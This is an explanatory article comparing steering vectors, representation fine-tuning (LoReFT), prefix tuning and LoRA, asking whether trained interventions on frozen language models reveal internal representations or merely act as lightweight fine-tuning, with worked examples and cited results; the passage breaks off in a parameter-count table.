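# Trained interventions on language models: interpretability or lightweight fine-tuning?

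## What are the four methods, and what is in dispute?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually then adapt it to a narrower purpose. The direct way is fine-tuning, which continues the training on new examples and can change every number in the model. Smaller methods leave those numbers unchanged and train a tiny addition, such as a single vector or a pair of thin matrices. Some of these methods come from engineers who wanted fine-tuning to use fewer computing resources. Others come from interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, where researchers alter a model's internal state to find out what that state represents. The two groups have developed very similar methods, and people disagree about whether a successful one reveals a fact about the model or merely changes the model.

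### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A series of layers then processes these vectors, each layer working on the output of the one before. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the experiments below, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

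Inside a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Each part computes its result from the vector and adds it back, without overwriting what was there. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

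The weights are the stored numbers that determine how each layer turns its input into its output. Training sets them by gradient descent, which repeatedly runs the model on some text, measures the error, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. When a model is frozen, its weights no longer change, but gradient descent can still work backwards through it to calculate how to adjust anything else that influenced the output. All four methods can use this to train a small added part while the weights stay fixed. If that part changes activations during a run and the rest of the model then computes as usual, the change is called an intervention.

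### Four small additions to a frozen model

A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to the residual stream, often at a single layer, to shift the model's behaviour in one direction, such as towards positive sentiment or away from flattery. The vector is the same for every input, and a multiplier sets its strength.

Representation fine-tuning lets the change depend on the activation. *ReFT* (2024) introduced a family of small trained functions, each of which replaces the activation at a chosen layer and token position with an edited version. The best-known member, LoReFT, edits the activation only along a few trained directions. Its design comes from interpretability experiments that swap parts of activations between inputs.

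Prefix tuning works through attention. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, started from ordinary prompting, where putting "Barack" before a gap makes the model far more likely to fill it with "Obama". They reasoned that some context might steer a model through a whole task, even if no sequence of real words would. So they trained a short run of vectors at every layer, which the model attends to as if they came from earlier text. They called these vectors "virtual tokens" and classed the method as lightweight fine-tuning, which freezes most of the model and adds small trainable modules.

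*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) aims to reduce the storage needed to adapt a model to many tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-3 separately for each task means keeping a full copy of its 175 billion weights every time. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a separate update to them. The update is the product of two thin matrices, so it can read from and write to only a few directions. After training, a developer can merge the update into the weights, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

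### Subtracted vectors and trained vectors

Steering vectors come from two different procedures, one of which involves no training. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard version of the untrained procedure. It uses multiple-choice questions in which one answer displays a trait and the other does not. It runs the model on each question with each answer, records the activation at the answer token, subtracts one activation from the other, and averages the differences. The result is called a difference-of-means vector. The model's output plays no part in choosing this vector, and the vector does not always change the output as intended. Across 40 data sets, Tan and colleagues found several on which it pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Some of the variation was linked to irrelevant details, such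 as whether the trait appeared under option A or option B.

An optimised steering vector starts as random numbers or zeros. A researcher adds it to the frozen model, scores the output, and uses gradient descent to change the vector until the score improves. Because the vector is trained only for its effect on the output, it need not resemble any difference between activations that the model produces unaided. Optimised vectors tend to steer better, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which calls them fine-tuned and distinguishes them from vectors made without optimisation and vectors taken from sparse autoencoders (separate networks that break activations into many simple components).

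Researchers trained steering vectors by gradient descent before they computed them by subtracting activations. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite order, saying that steering vectors traditionally come from contrasting prompts and that more recent work has shown they can be "trained, not merely computed". *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces steering in language models back to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit whose value researchers could fix to set the sentiment of generated text. Vectors found by gradient descent came next, followed in 2023 by Activation Addition, which subtracts activations on prompt pairs such as "Love" and "Hate". In an early case of gradient descent, Subramani and colleagues optimised one vector per sentence until a frozen LSTM, an older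 type of language model, reproduced that sentence. Li and Liang mention this work as a forerunner of prefix tuning, so prefix tuning and steering vectors share an ancestor.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea to GPT-2. They added a random vector to the hidden states of the frozen model, then used gradient descent to adjust the vector so that the model made a target sentence more probable. Afterwards the model needed only a start marker and the vector to write out the sentence. Recovery was perfect when the vector was added at the middle layers, with a score of 100 on a measure of overlap with the target. The score fell to 34 when the vector was added before the first layer and below 7 just before the output.

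They nevertheless described the vectors as extracted "without fine-tuning", on the hypothesis that the information needed to produce a sentence is "already encoded within the model". But the vector itself could hold the sentence, since by their calculation it takes 1,536 bytes of storage and a sentence of 128 words takes 896. To test this, they also tried to recover shuffled sentences and random strings of tokens. Recovery was best for real sentences, worse for shuffled ones and worst for random strings, so the frozen model does contribute its knowledge of English. This does not show that the model encoded the sentence before the search began. They also ran the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences. For 63 of the sentences, all eight searches succeeded, and they ended at nearby but different vectors.

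In the same study, Subramani and colleagues averaged the trained vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews and those for 100 negative ones, then subtracted one average from the other. When they added twice that difference to the vector for "the taste is excellent!", GPT-2 wrote "the taste is unpleasant."

### The linear representation hypothesis

This kind of arithmetic makes sense if the linear representation hypothesis is correct. The hypothesis holds that a network represents a feature of its input, such as sentiment or grammatical gender, as a direction in activation space. How far an activation lies along that direction gives the strength of the feature, and adding the direction should insert the feature.

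How much of the linear representation hypothesis is true depends on the version, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The strong form is false, since GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has many confirmed cases but is very hard to refute, because a failure can always mean that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, for example, linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the player's own pieces from the opponent's. The survey also distinguishes measuring a concept along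 a direction from changing the concept by adding a direction. A well-known proof connects the two, but only for a model's last layer, and most steering happens in earlier layers.

### Four claims about a sentiment direction

Suppose a researcher has found a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent sentiment. The researcher could make four claims, each stronger than the one before: that a classifier can decode sentiment from the activations, that changing the activations along this direction changes the model's behaviour, that the model uses a sentiment variable in its ordinary operation, and that this direction, and no other, is that variable. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence on all four, and *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) examines similar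 questions with tighter controls.

Decoding is the easiest to establish. Tigges and colleagues derived sentiment directions from template sentences about films, then looked at which tokens of ordinary web text lay furthest along them in GPT-2. Whether a token lay on the positive or negative side matched GPT-4's classification of its sentiment 78–89% of the time, depending on how they had found the direction. Khan and colleagues built directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models and trained a probe, a small classifier, using only a text's position along those directions. It sorted tweets into positive and negative with 89% and 91% accuracy, compared with 53% and 54% for random directions. But the probe learned to do this from labelled examples, and the model itself may never use the same information in this way.

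Testing whether a direction affects behaviour requires intervening on the model. Tigges and colleagues added growing amounts of the negative direction while a model continued an enthusiastic film review, and the continuations became gradually more negative. Khan and colleagues compared their directions with 50 random ones of equal size. Their direction from negative to positive emotions moved the model's sentiment score more than any random direction did, once they had removed variation common in neutral text. Without that step, it moved the score less than the most effective random direction. Random directions evidently shift sentiment a little too, so an effect is hard to interpret without that comparison.

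Showing that a model uses a direction in ordinary operation requires evidence from the model when nobody is steering it. One approach is to remove the direction and measure how performance changes. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly and erased the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%, while erasing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. They also traced attention heads that pick up sentiment from adjectives and verbs, gather it at neutral tokens such as commas, and pass it to the end of the text. The tracing is more persuasive than the erasure result because it identifies a route by which the information reaches the answer.

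Later results are more modest. Khan and colleagues scaled their removals so that emotion directions and random directions disturbed the activations equally. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than removing random ones in one model and 1.1 points more in the other, though the second difference was borderline. On film reviews, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports clear damage in three models from removing a similar direction, but the damaged "readout" was a separate classifier trained on activations at the same layer. This measure did not involve the model's own answers, so the result is better evidence that emotion can be decoded from the activations than that the model uses the direction.

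The evidence that the sentiment direction is unique is shaky. Tigges and colleagues found their direction by five methods, including difference of means, a probe, and distributed alignment search, which trains a direction for its effect on the output. In GPT-2's first layer, the five results were between about 8 and 43 degrees apart, whereas random directions are nearly perpendicular. Tigges and colleagues took them for noisy estimates of a single direction, but they were far from interchangeable. In another model, Pythia-1.4b, swapping sentiment between real film reviews along the direction found by distributed alignment search reversed the model's verdict 53.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% along the difference-of-means direction. Either training had got closer to the variable the model uses, or it had found a more effective way to change the output, and we cannot tell which from those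 percentages.

Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or "merely the first principal component" (the best single summary) of several task-specific directions. In Khan and colleagues' work, the emotion directions together span 41–67% of a sentiment direction computed from labelled reviews and tweets. Removing "emotion" therefore also removes much of "sentiment", so they decline to infer a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

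### The same vector under two descriptions

Subramani and colleagues trained a vector by gradient descent on a frozen model and described it as extracted from the model without fine-tuning. Four years later, Bao and colleagues credited that work as an origin of steering vectors, but they put vectors trained by nearly the same procedure under the label "fine-tuned" and asked what would make them a "viable engineering tool".

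Sometimes both descriptions appear in one paper. Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, and came close to full fine-tuning on most tests and beat it on a few. They conclude that training steering vectors is a lightweight substitute for fine-tuning, and that the reasoning skills were "already latent in the pretrained network". The second conclusion depends on their stated assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has. A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), examines a vector trained at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with the word "To". Appending "To" to the prompt, without the vector, recovered about three quarters of the gain, which is a discovery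 about the model but a more modest one than latent reasoning skill.

Ostermann and colleagues would resolve the dispute by classifying steering as a form of adaptation, alongside fine-tuning and prompting. Someone who only wants to adapt a model needs to show only that the vector changes its behaviour as intended. Someone who claims that the vector reveals how the model works must also show that the model ordinarily uses that direction, and calling it *the* sentiment direction further requires evidence that it is the only one.

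## How did a tool for finding causal variables become a fine-tuning method?

Distributed alignment search tests whether a network uses a particular variable to work out an answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to explain networks that had already learned their task. A year later, *ReFT* kept most of the formula, changed the source of one value and the training objective, and used the result to improve language models on new tasks. This is the clearest case of an interpretability tool becoming a fine-tuning method, because the change can be followed term by term.

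### Swapping part of an activation between two inputs

The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. A researcher runs the model on the source and records an activation, then runs the model on the base and replaces part of the activation at the same place with the corresponding part of the recorded one. If that part holds a variable, the model should answer as if that variable had its source value and everything else had its base value.

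To predict that answer, the researcher needs a hypothesis in the form of a small algorithm with named variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two true-or-false inputs and outputs whether both are true. The hypothesis is that the network stores the first input in one place and the second in another, then combines them. Suppose the base is "false, true" and the source is "true, true". If the hypothesis is right, swapping in the first variable from the source should change the answer from false to true. But swapping the first of the network's two hidden units leaves the answer at false, so the hypothesis looks wrong.

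In fact the hypothesis is right and the swap was in the wrong place. The network's weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a mixture of both. If the researcher swaps along the rotated direction that holds the first input, the answer changes to true, and every other swap also comes out as the algorithm predicts. A swap along directions that cut across many units is a distributed interchange intervention, and it replaces the base activation with

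b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

Here b is the base activation and s is the source activation. The rows of the matrix R are mutually perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace to be swapped. Rb and Rs are the positions of the base and source activations along those directions. Multiplying the difference Rs − Rb by Rᵀ turns it back into a full-sized vector, which the formula adds to b. The resulting activation has the source's values inside the subspace and the base's values everywhere else.

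### Training the directions

Nobody knows the right directions in advance for a network of realistic size, so distributed alignment search finds them by gradient descent. For each pair of inputs, the hypothesised algorithm gives the answer the swap should produce, called the counterfactual label. The procedure carries out the swap in the network, measures how far the network's answer is from that label, and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network and the algorithm stay fixed, so training changes only the directions.

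The resulting score, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a puzzle with two pairs of objects, where the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. Under their main hypothesis, the network first checks each pair and then compares the two results. Distributed alignment search found directions in the first layer that scored 100%, while the best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search scored 60%. A rival hypothesis, that the network keeps the identity of the first object, never scored above 55%, with chance at about 50%. The rival's failure is important evidence because a high score would mean little if training could find directions that made any hypothesis succeed. In very large networks with random weights, the search did push the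 score above chance.

A subspace can score perfectly as one variable and still encode something else. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence implies another. They found a subspace that scored 100% as a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". When they searched within that subspace, they found that it split almost perfectly into two parts that encoded which words were present, rather than the relation between them.

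Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and used training to set the size of the subspace as well. They told Alpaca to say yes only if a price fell between two limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would solve the task. The two that check the price against the lower limit or against both limits scored at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. The two that use the midpoint of the range or store the range as a single item peaked at about 72%, against a baseline of about 60% for random directions.

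### From a borrowed value to a learned one

LoReFT keeps the subspace and changes what goes into it:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

In this formula, h is the activation to be edited, W is a trained matrix of the same shape as R, and b is a trained list of constants (no longer the base activation). LoReFT inserts Wh + b, which is calculated from h itself, whereas distributed alignment search inserts Rs, which is measured while the model processes another input.

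The training label also changes. Distributed alignment search trains R to produce the answer that a hypothesis predicts after a swap. LoReFT trains R, W and b on task examples to produce the correct answer, as ordinary fine-tuning does. It uses no source input or hypothesis, so nobody has to specify which variable the subspace holds, and there is no interchange-intervention accuracy to compute. A high score means that the edited model does the task well.

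In practice, *ReFT* edits the first few and last few tokens of the prompt, often at every layer, with a separate R, W and b for each. For LLaMA-7B, that comes to about 2 million trained parameters. The rotation matrix that Wu and colleagues trained to interpret Alpaca, a model of the same size, has 16.8 million, about eight times as many.

*ReFT* also describes DiReFT, h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), a variant that needs less compute. It leaves out the subtraction and does not require perpendicular directions. The paper likens it to LoRA applied directly to activations at chosen token positions.

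### Both edits on one activation

Geiger and colleagues' two-input network is small enough that we can work through both edits by hand (figures are rounded). For the input "false, true", its hidden units have the values (−0.34, 0.94). The network adds these values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs true if the result is above zero. Here the result is −1.20, so it outputs false. The direction R = (0.94, 0.34) encodes the first input.

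For the interchange intervention, the source is "true, true", which gives the activation (0.60, 1.28). The base measures 0 along R and the source measures 1. The edit therefore adds R once:

(−0.34, 0.94) + 1 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28)

The final result is now 0.08 and the answer is true. Here, the edited activation is exactly the one the network produces for "true, true".

Now suppose that someone wants the same frozen network to do a different task, which is to report the second input and ignore the first. One solution that LoReFT could learn uses the same R, with W = (−1.03, 2.82) and b = 0. For "false, true", Wh + b comes to 3, so the edit adds R three times:

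(−0.34, 0.94) + 3 × (0.94, 0.34) = (2.48, 1.97)

The final result is 2.64, so the answer is true by a wide margin. When the second input is false, the edit inserts 0 and the answer is false, so the network does the new task perfectly. But no input to this network gives a value of 3 along R, since the first input can only be 0 or 1. R used to hold the first input, and now it also carries information about the second. Someone who saw only the perfect score might wrongly conclude that the network stored its second input along R.

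An interchange intervention inserts a value that the model itself produced on some real input. LoReFT learns the value it inserts, so it can use any value that lowers the training error, even one the model would never produce on its own.

Even interchange interventions only partly guarantee natural activations, because they can combine two natural values into an unnatural activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the point at the right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of the point at the top gives a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. They also measured activations after swaps in the method that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca, and found them further from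 the natural ones than ordinary variation would explain. They stress that this need not make the original conclusions wrong, since the difference may not affect the rest of the network. With LoReFT, though, the value inside the subspace can itself be unnatural.

### The 2024 results

*ReFT* (2024) promoted its method mainly as a way to get high accuracy while training very few parameters. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT averaged 80.2% across eight commonsense tests, compared with 74.7% for LoRA and 64.6% for prefix tuning. The number of parameters it trained was equal to 0.031% of the model's total, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. On four arithmetic tests, LoReFT scored 42.6%, behind LoRA at 46.9% but ahead of prefix tuning at 35.0%.

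LoReFT's lead on commonsense is real but uneven. About a third of it came from a single test, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. LoReFT scored 93.1% on it and LoRA scored 78.1%. The LoRA figures came from earlier publications, and LoReFT had trained for more passes through the data. When rerun with the same number of passes, LoReFT scored 79.5% on commonsense, which barely changes the comparison, and 39.3% on arithmetic, which widens its deficit.

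*ReFT* suggests that LoReFT did worse on arithmetic because edits to the prompt may lose their effect as the answer grows longer. The arithmetic tests need several written steps, while the commonsense tests need only a short answer. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because LoReFT did well on another task with long answers. After training on examples of good responses, Llama-2 7B with LoReFT beat an older OpenAI model in 85.6% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for full fine-tuning.

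### Which parts of the formula matter

*ReFT* also took the LoReFT formula apart and retrained several versions on the arithmetic tests. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Edit to the activation | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant: h + Rᵀb | 31.3 | 39.5 |
| Replace the current value with a constant: h + Rᵀ(b − Rh) | 37.1 | 47.4 |
| Add a value that depends on h: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b) | 42.9 | 49.3 |
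| Full LoReFT: h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The version in the first row is effectively an optimised steering vector, since Rᵀb is the same for every input. It scores 11 points below full LoReFT on the smaller model and 10 below on the larger one. Much of LoReFT's strength therefore comes from letting the edit depend on the activation. However, the constant versions have half as many trained parameters as full LoReFT, which may explain part of the gap.

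The last two rows differ only in whether the formula subtracts the current value, Rh, before inserting the new one. That subtraction is what makes the interchange intervention a swap. In LoReFT it makes no real difference to the score, and a little algebra shows why. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the formula in an expanded form:

(I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. Since W can be any matrix of the right shape, W − R can be too, so a version without the subtraction can learn exactly the same edits with a different W. Subtraction does help when the inserted value is a constant, as in the second row, because there is then no W that could replace the subtraction.

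LoReFT also works without the requirement that its directions be perpendicular, scoring 42.4% on the smaller model and 49.0% on the larger. DiReFT, which drops both features and used its own training settings, scored 40.6% and 48.0%. *ReFT* took the idea of editing a subspace from distributed alignment search, but the features that made the original edit a controlled swap contribute little to LoReFT's accuracy.

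### Later comparisons with LoRA

LoReFT has done less well in later studies. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested ReFT and LoRA on four newer models, with six tasks for each. ReFT averaged between 2.8 and 10.9 points below full fine-tuning. LoRA ranged from 2.2 points below to 0.8 above, but it trained about ten times as many parameters as ReFT. On an instruction-following test, the two methods scored about the same once ReFT edited every layer.

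Editing activations does not seem to be the weakness in itself. Adila and colleagues' own method also passes activations through a small trained function, but it doesn't require perpendicular directions, and it came within a point of full fine-tuning on average. They were promoting that method, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only weight updates can match full fine-tuning.

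LoReFT has continued to do poorly at arithmetic. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used LoReFT and LoRA to fine-tune five models that could already follow instructions, on one set of easier mathematics problems and one set of harder ones. LoReFT's average score was lower than LoRA's in all ten comparisons, and lower than the untuned model's in nine. On the easier problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.8% untuned, 85.2% with LoRA and 76.7% with LoReFT. LoRA's tiny improvement suggests that these models had little left to gain from the training data, but LoReFT made most of them worse.

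Liang and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline in a simpler relative of LoReFT that rescales each activation and adds a trained vector. The tuned model did worse partly because it began its solutions badly. When the original model was given those opening steps to finish, it did worse than when it started from scratch, and longer openings did more harm. They also found that the trained vectors often pushed activations along the direction that encodes the size of numbers, far enough to cause mistakes in addition. By their count, confused or forgotten numbers made up 18% of the errors, so this effect explains only part of the decline, but it shows how an edit trained for one purpose can disturb other information in the same activation.

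### More interpretable, or a source of new pathways?

*ReFT* concludes that its method is "more interpretable than any existing PEFTs". PEFTs are parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, such as LoRA and prefix tuning. In its discussion of limitations, the paper suggests that ReFT may work because it "creates new causal pathways or modifies the strength of some existing ones", but leaves the question to future research.

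*ReFT* supports the first claim most directly with an experiment in combining skills. It trained eight directions in two groups of four, one to complete sentences in German and the other to follow instructions in English. With both groups active, LLaMA-7B answered English questions with lists of advice in German, even though the groups had not been trained together. *ReFT* gives sample answers but no scores, so it is hard to know how reliably this works. The result suggests that separate subspaces can hold separate trained skills, which would make ReFT easier to inspect and control than an update spread across many weight matrices.

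*ReFT* generalises from its success at instruction-following. If edits to a few directions, each spread across many neurons, can change behaviour on a vast range of tasks, then researchers who study neurons one at a time are probably using the wrong unit. This is a reasonable argument about where a model can be controlled, but it does not show what those directions represented before the edits were trained.

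Whether the two claims conflict depends on what "interpretable" means. A LoReFT edit is interpretable in the sense that a researcher can say exactly which layers, tokens and directions it changes, even if it creates a new pathway. Distributed alignment search, however, is meant to explain how the original model works. If LoReFT succeeds by creating new pathways, its success is poor evidence for that kind of explanation.

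In the two-input network, for instance, R was part of the original mechanism, and the later computation already responded to it. W was new, and it connected the second input to a direction that had previously held only the first. A trained LoReFT edit on a language model could be a similar mixture of old and new parts, and we couldn't tell them apart from its accuracy on the task. To check, we could remove W and b and use the trained R for interchange interventions on the original model. If those swaps changed the answers as a stated hypothesis predicted, and rival hypotheses failed to predict the changes, that would be evidence that the model already used the subspace. The objections to distributed alignment search would still apply, as they do to any trained subspace.

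Several of the researchers behind ReFT later treated LoReFT as ordinary fine-tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma models bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. It listed LoReFT beside LoRA as a fine-tuning baseline and introduced a separate method, ReFT-r1, as the interpretable option. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect whether a concept is present in the text and to steer the model towards it. In LoReFT, W reads from the activation and R determines where the edit goes, and nothing requires them to concern the same concept. ReFT-r1's direction has a clearer meaning than LoReFT's because labelled examples test what it detects, although a direction can detect a concept that the model never uses in that form. Prompting steered best overall and fine-tuning came second, but ReFT-r1 was competitive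 with both.

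## Are the four methods the same operation?

All four methods change a model's activations, so we can write each as h + Δh, where Δh is what the method adds to an activation h. This shared form is weak evidence that they are the same operation, although some researchers treat them as versions of one. Any change to a model's weights also changes its activations, so we can write it the same way by defining Δh as the new activation minus the old one. Adila and colleagues do this for full fine-tuning and call the result an "oracle", because nobody can compute it without running the fine-tuned model. The four methods differ in how Δh depends on the input and in where they add it.

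### Constant changes and changes that depend on the input

For a steering vector v, with its multiplier included,

Δh = v

and v is the same for every input. Many network layers finish by adding a fixed list of numbers called a bias. Adding v at every token gives exactly the same result as adding v to that bias, however large v is. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, rely on this when they describe steering as a kind of weight update. It holds for any constant vector, so the algebra cannot tell a trained vector from a difference of means.

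LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where A and B are the two thin matrices. The output changes from Wh to Wh + BAh, so

Δh = BAh

Here h is the activation that enters the matrix. Each row of A measures h along one direction, and LoRA adds each column of B to the matrix's output in proportion to the corresponding measurement.

At rank one, A is a single row and B is a single column. Suppose A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 2). The activation (3, 1) has a component of 3 along A, so LoRA adds (0, 6). The activation (−1, 1) has a component of −1, so LoRA adds (0, −2). Rank-one LoRA is therefore a steering vector whose multiplier depends on each token's activation and can be negative. LoReFT, whose formula is in the previous section, adds a low-rank function of h plus a constant.

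### What a prefix does to attention

An attention head compares the current token with each token it can attend to and scores each one. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives each token a share of the attention. The head's output t is the average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by these shares.

A one-token prefix adds one more key, which receives a score, and one more value. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out the effect. If the prefix draws a share a of the attention, the output changes from t to

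(1 − a)t + av

where v is now the prefix token's value. The change is therefore a(v − t), which moves the output part of the way from t towards v.

Take a head that sees two tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their exponentials are 4 and 1, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and t is (0.8, 0.2). We now add a prefix token with an exponential of 2.14 and a value of (0, 2). The total rises from 5 to 7.14, which gives the prefix a share of 0.3. The new output is

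0.7 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.3 × (0, 2) = (0.56, 0.74)

The two original tokens now have shares of 0.56 and 0.14, so the first still receives four times as much attention as the second. A prefix cannot change that ratio in this layer, because it only adds to the total that both tokens' exponentials are divided by. LoRA can change the ratio by updating the matrices that produce the queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out skills a model already has but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

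The change in this example is (−0.24, 0.54). If the two tokens had swapped shares, so that t was (0.2, 0.8), the same prefix share of 0.3 would have produced a change of (−0.06, 0.36). So a prefix is not equivalent to a constant vector even when a stays fixed, and a usually varies too. In a longer text, the tokens' exponentials might add up to 50, which would cut the prefix's share from 30% to about 4%, whereas a steering vector stays the same size however long the text is.

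A prefix also has no exact "off" setting. A steering vector of zero leaves the model unchanged, and so does LoRA when B is zero. But a prefix always receives some attention, because the exponential in the softmax is never zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* accordingly treats LoRA as a movement from the original model through the space of possible weights, and prefix tuning as an extension of the network.

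### Longer prefixes and new directions

With several prefix tokens, v becomes a weighted average of their values. *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (2024) writes this average as softmax(xA)B, where x is the head's input and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. In the same notation, LoRA's change is xAB, so the number of prefix tokens corresponds to LoRA's rank. But because of the softmax, a prefix can only mix its values in varying proportions, while LoRA can add or subtract any amount of each direction.

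An earlier comparison, *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021), points out that a prefix acts on each attention head separately. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads, each head handles 128 numbers, so a prefix of 128 tokens is enough to cover every direction in every head. A single low-rank module acting on the heads' combined output would need a rank of 4,096 to do the same. Trained prefixes may not use this freedom. In those that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was divided among the prefix tokens in nearly the same way regardless of the input, so the average value hardly changed direction.

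*ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prefix can do things that LoRA cannot. Its example is a single attention layer and a text in which every token's vector lies on the same line. The tokens belong to two classes, and the layer should produce one new direction for the first class and another, perpendicular to it, for the second. Updating the query and key matrices with LoRA only changes the mixture of values that already lie on one line. Updating the value matrix moves the line, but the values still lie on a single line, whatever the rank of the update. A two-token prefix can supply both new directions, and its keys can match each class of token to the right one.

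The proof is sound, but it uses a very unusual text. Real texts contain many tokens pointing in many directions, so the comparison is between the length of the prefix and the rank of the update. Ten prefix tokens can add at most ten new directions and rank-8 LoRA on the value matrix at most eight, though both numbers are easy to raise.

The example does not contradict Petrov and colleagues' claim that prefix tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, although even an unrestricted update to the layer's matrices would fail on it. Their model gives every token a separate position marker, so its tokens can never all lie on one line, as they do in the example.

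### Attention in later layers

The limit on reordering attention applies only to the layer where the prefix sits. The next layer calculates its queries and keys from that layer's output, so the prefix can change the attention pattern there.

A steering vector has a similar indirect effect, which we can calculate if we ignore normalisation and position information. The score that token i gives to token j is hᵢᵀHhⱼ, where H combines the query and key matrices. Adding v to every activation turns the score into

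hᵢᵀHhⱼ + vᵀHhⱼ + terms that are the same for every j

The last terms multiply every exponential by the same factor, so they cancel when the head calculates shares. The remaining added term, vᵀHhⱼ, depends only on the token being attended to. A steering vector could therefore make every position attend more to negative words, but this term cannot make one position attend more to verbs and another to nouns. LoRA on the query and key matrices changes H, which adds a term that depends on both tokens. Petrov and colleagues reach a similar result for the layer after a prefix, where each new term depends on the content of only one token.

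Over dozens of layers, such effects can build up. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that the limit on attention patterns matters in shallow networks but does not explain why prefix tuning performs poorly on modern language models. After they trained a prefix on Llama 2 7B, the last layer divided its attention among the real tokens very differently, but they showed this for only two texts, so it is unclear how often such large changes happen. They also compared activations in the 18th layer of a small Qwen model before and after training. The similarity was 0.998 for LoRA and 0.824 for a 32-token prefix, where 1 means no change. The prefix changed the activations more than LoRA did, even though it cannot reorder attention in any single layer.

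Wang and colleagues blame the softmax. Because the shares must add up to one, a strong prefix reduces the input's influence, while a weak one achieves little. Their method moves the trained part outside the softmax, where it adds a function of the query to t without shrinking t. It beat ordinary prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 points in six tests with very few training examples. But they also replaced the prefix with a more flexible function, so we don't know how much of the gain came from moving the trained part outside the softmax.

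### How many parameters each method trains

The table gives typical sizes for a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the dimensions of LLaMA-7B. These sizes hold if keys, values and queries are all full-width, each prefix token has its own key and value in every layer, and LoReFT shares one edit per layer across all the tokens it changes.

| Method | Calculation | Trained parameters |
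|---|---|---|
| One steering vector per layer | 4,096 × 32 | 131,072 |
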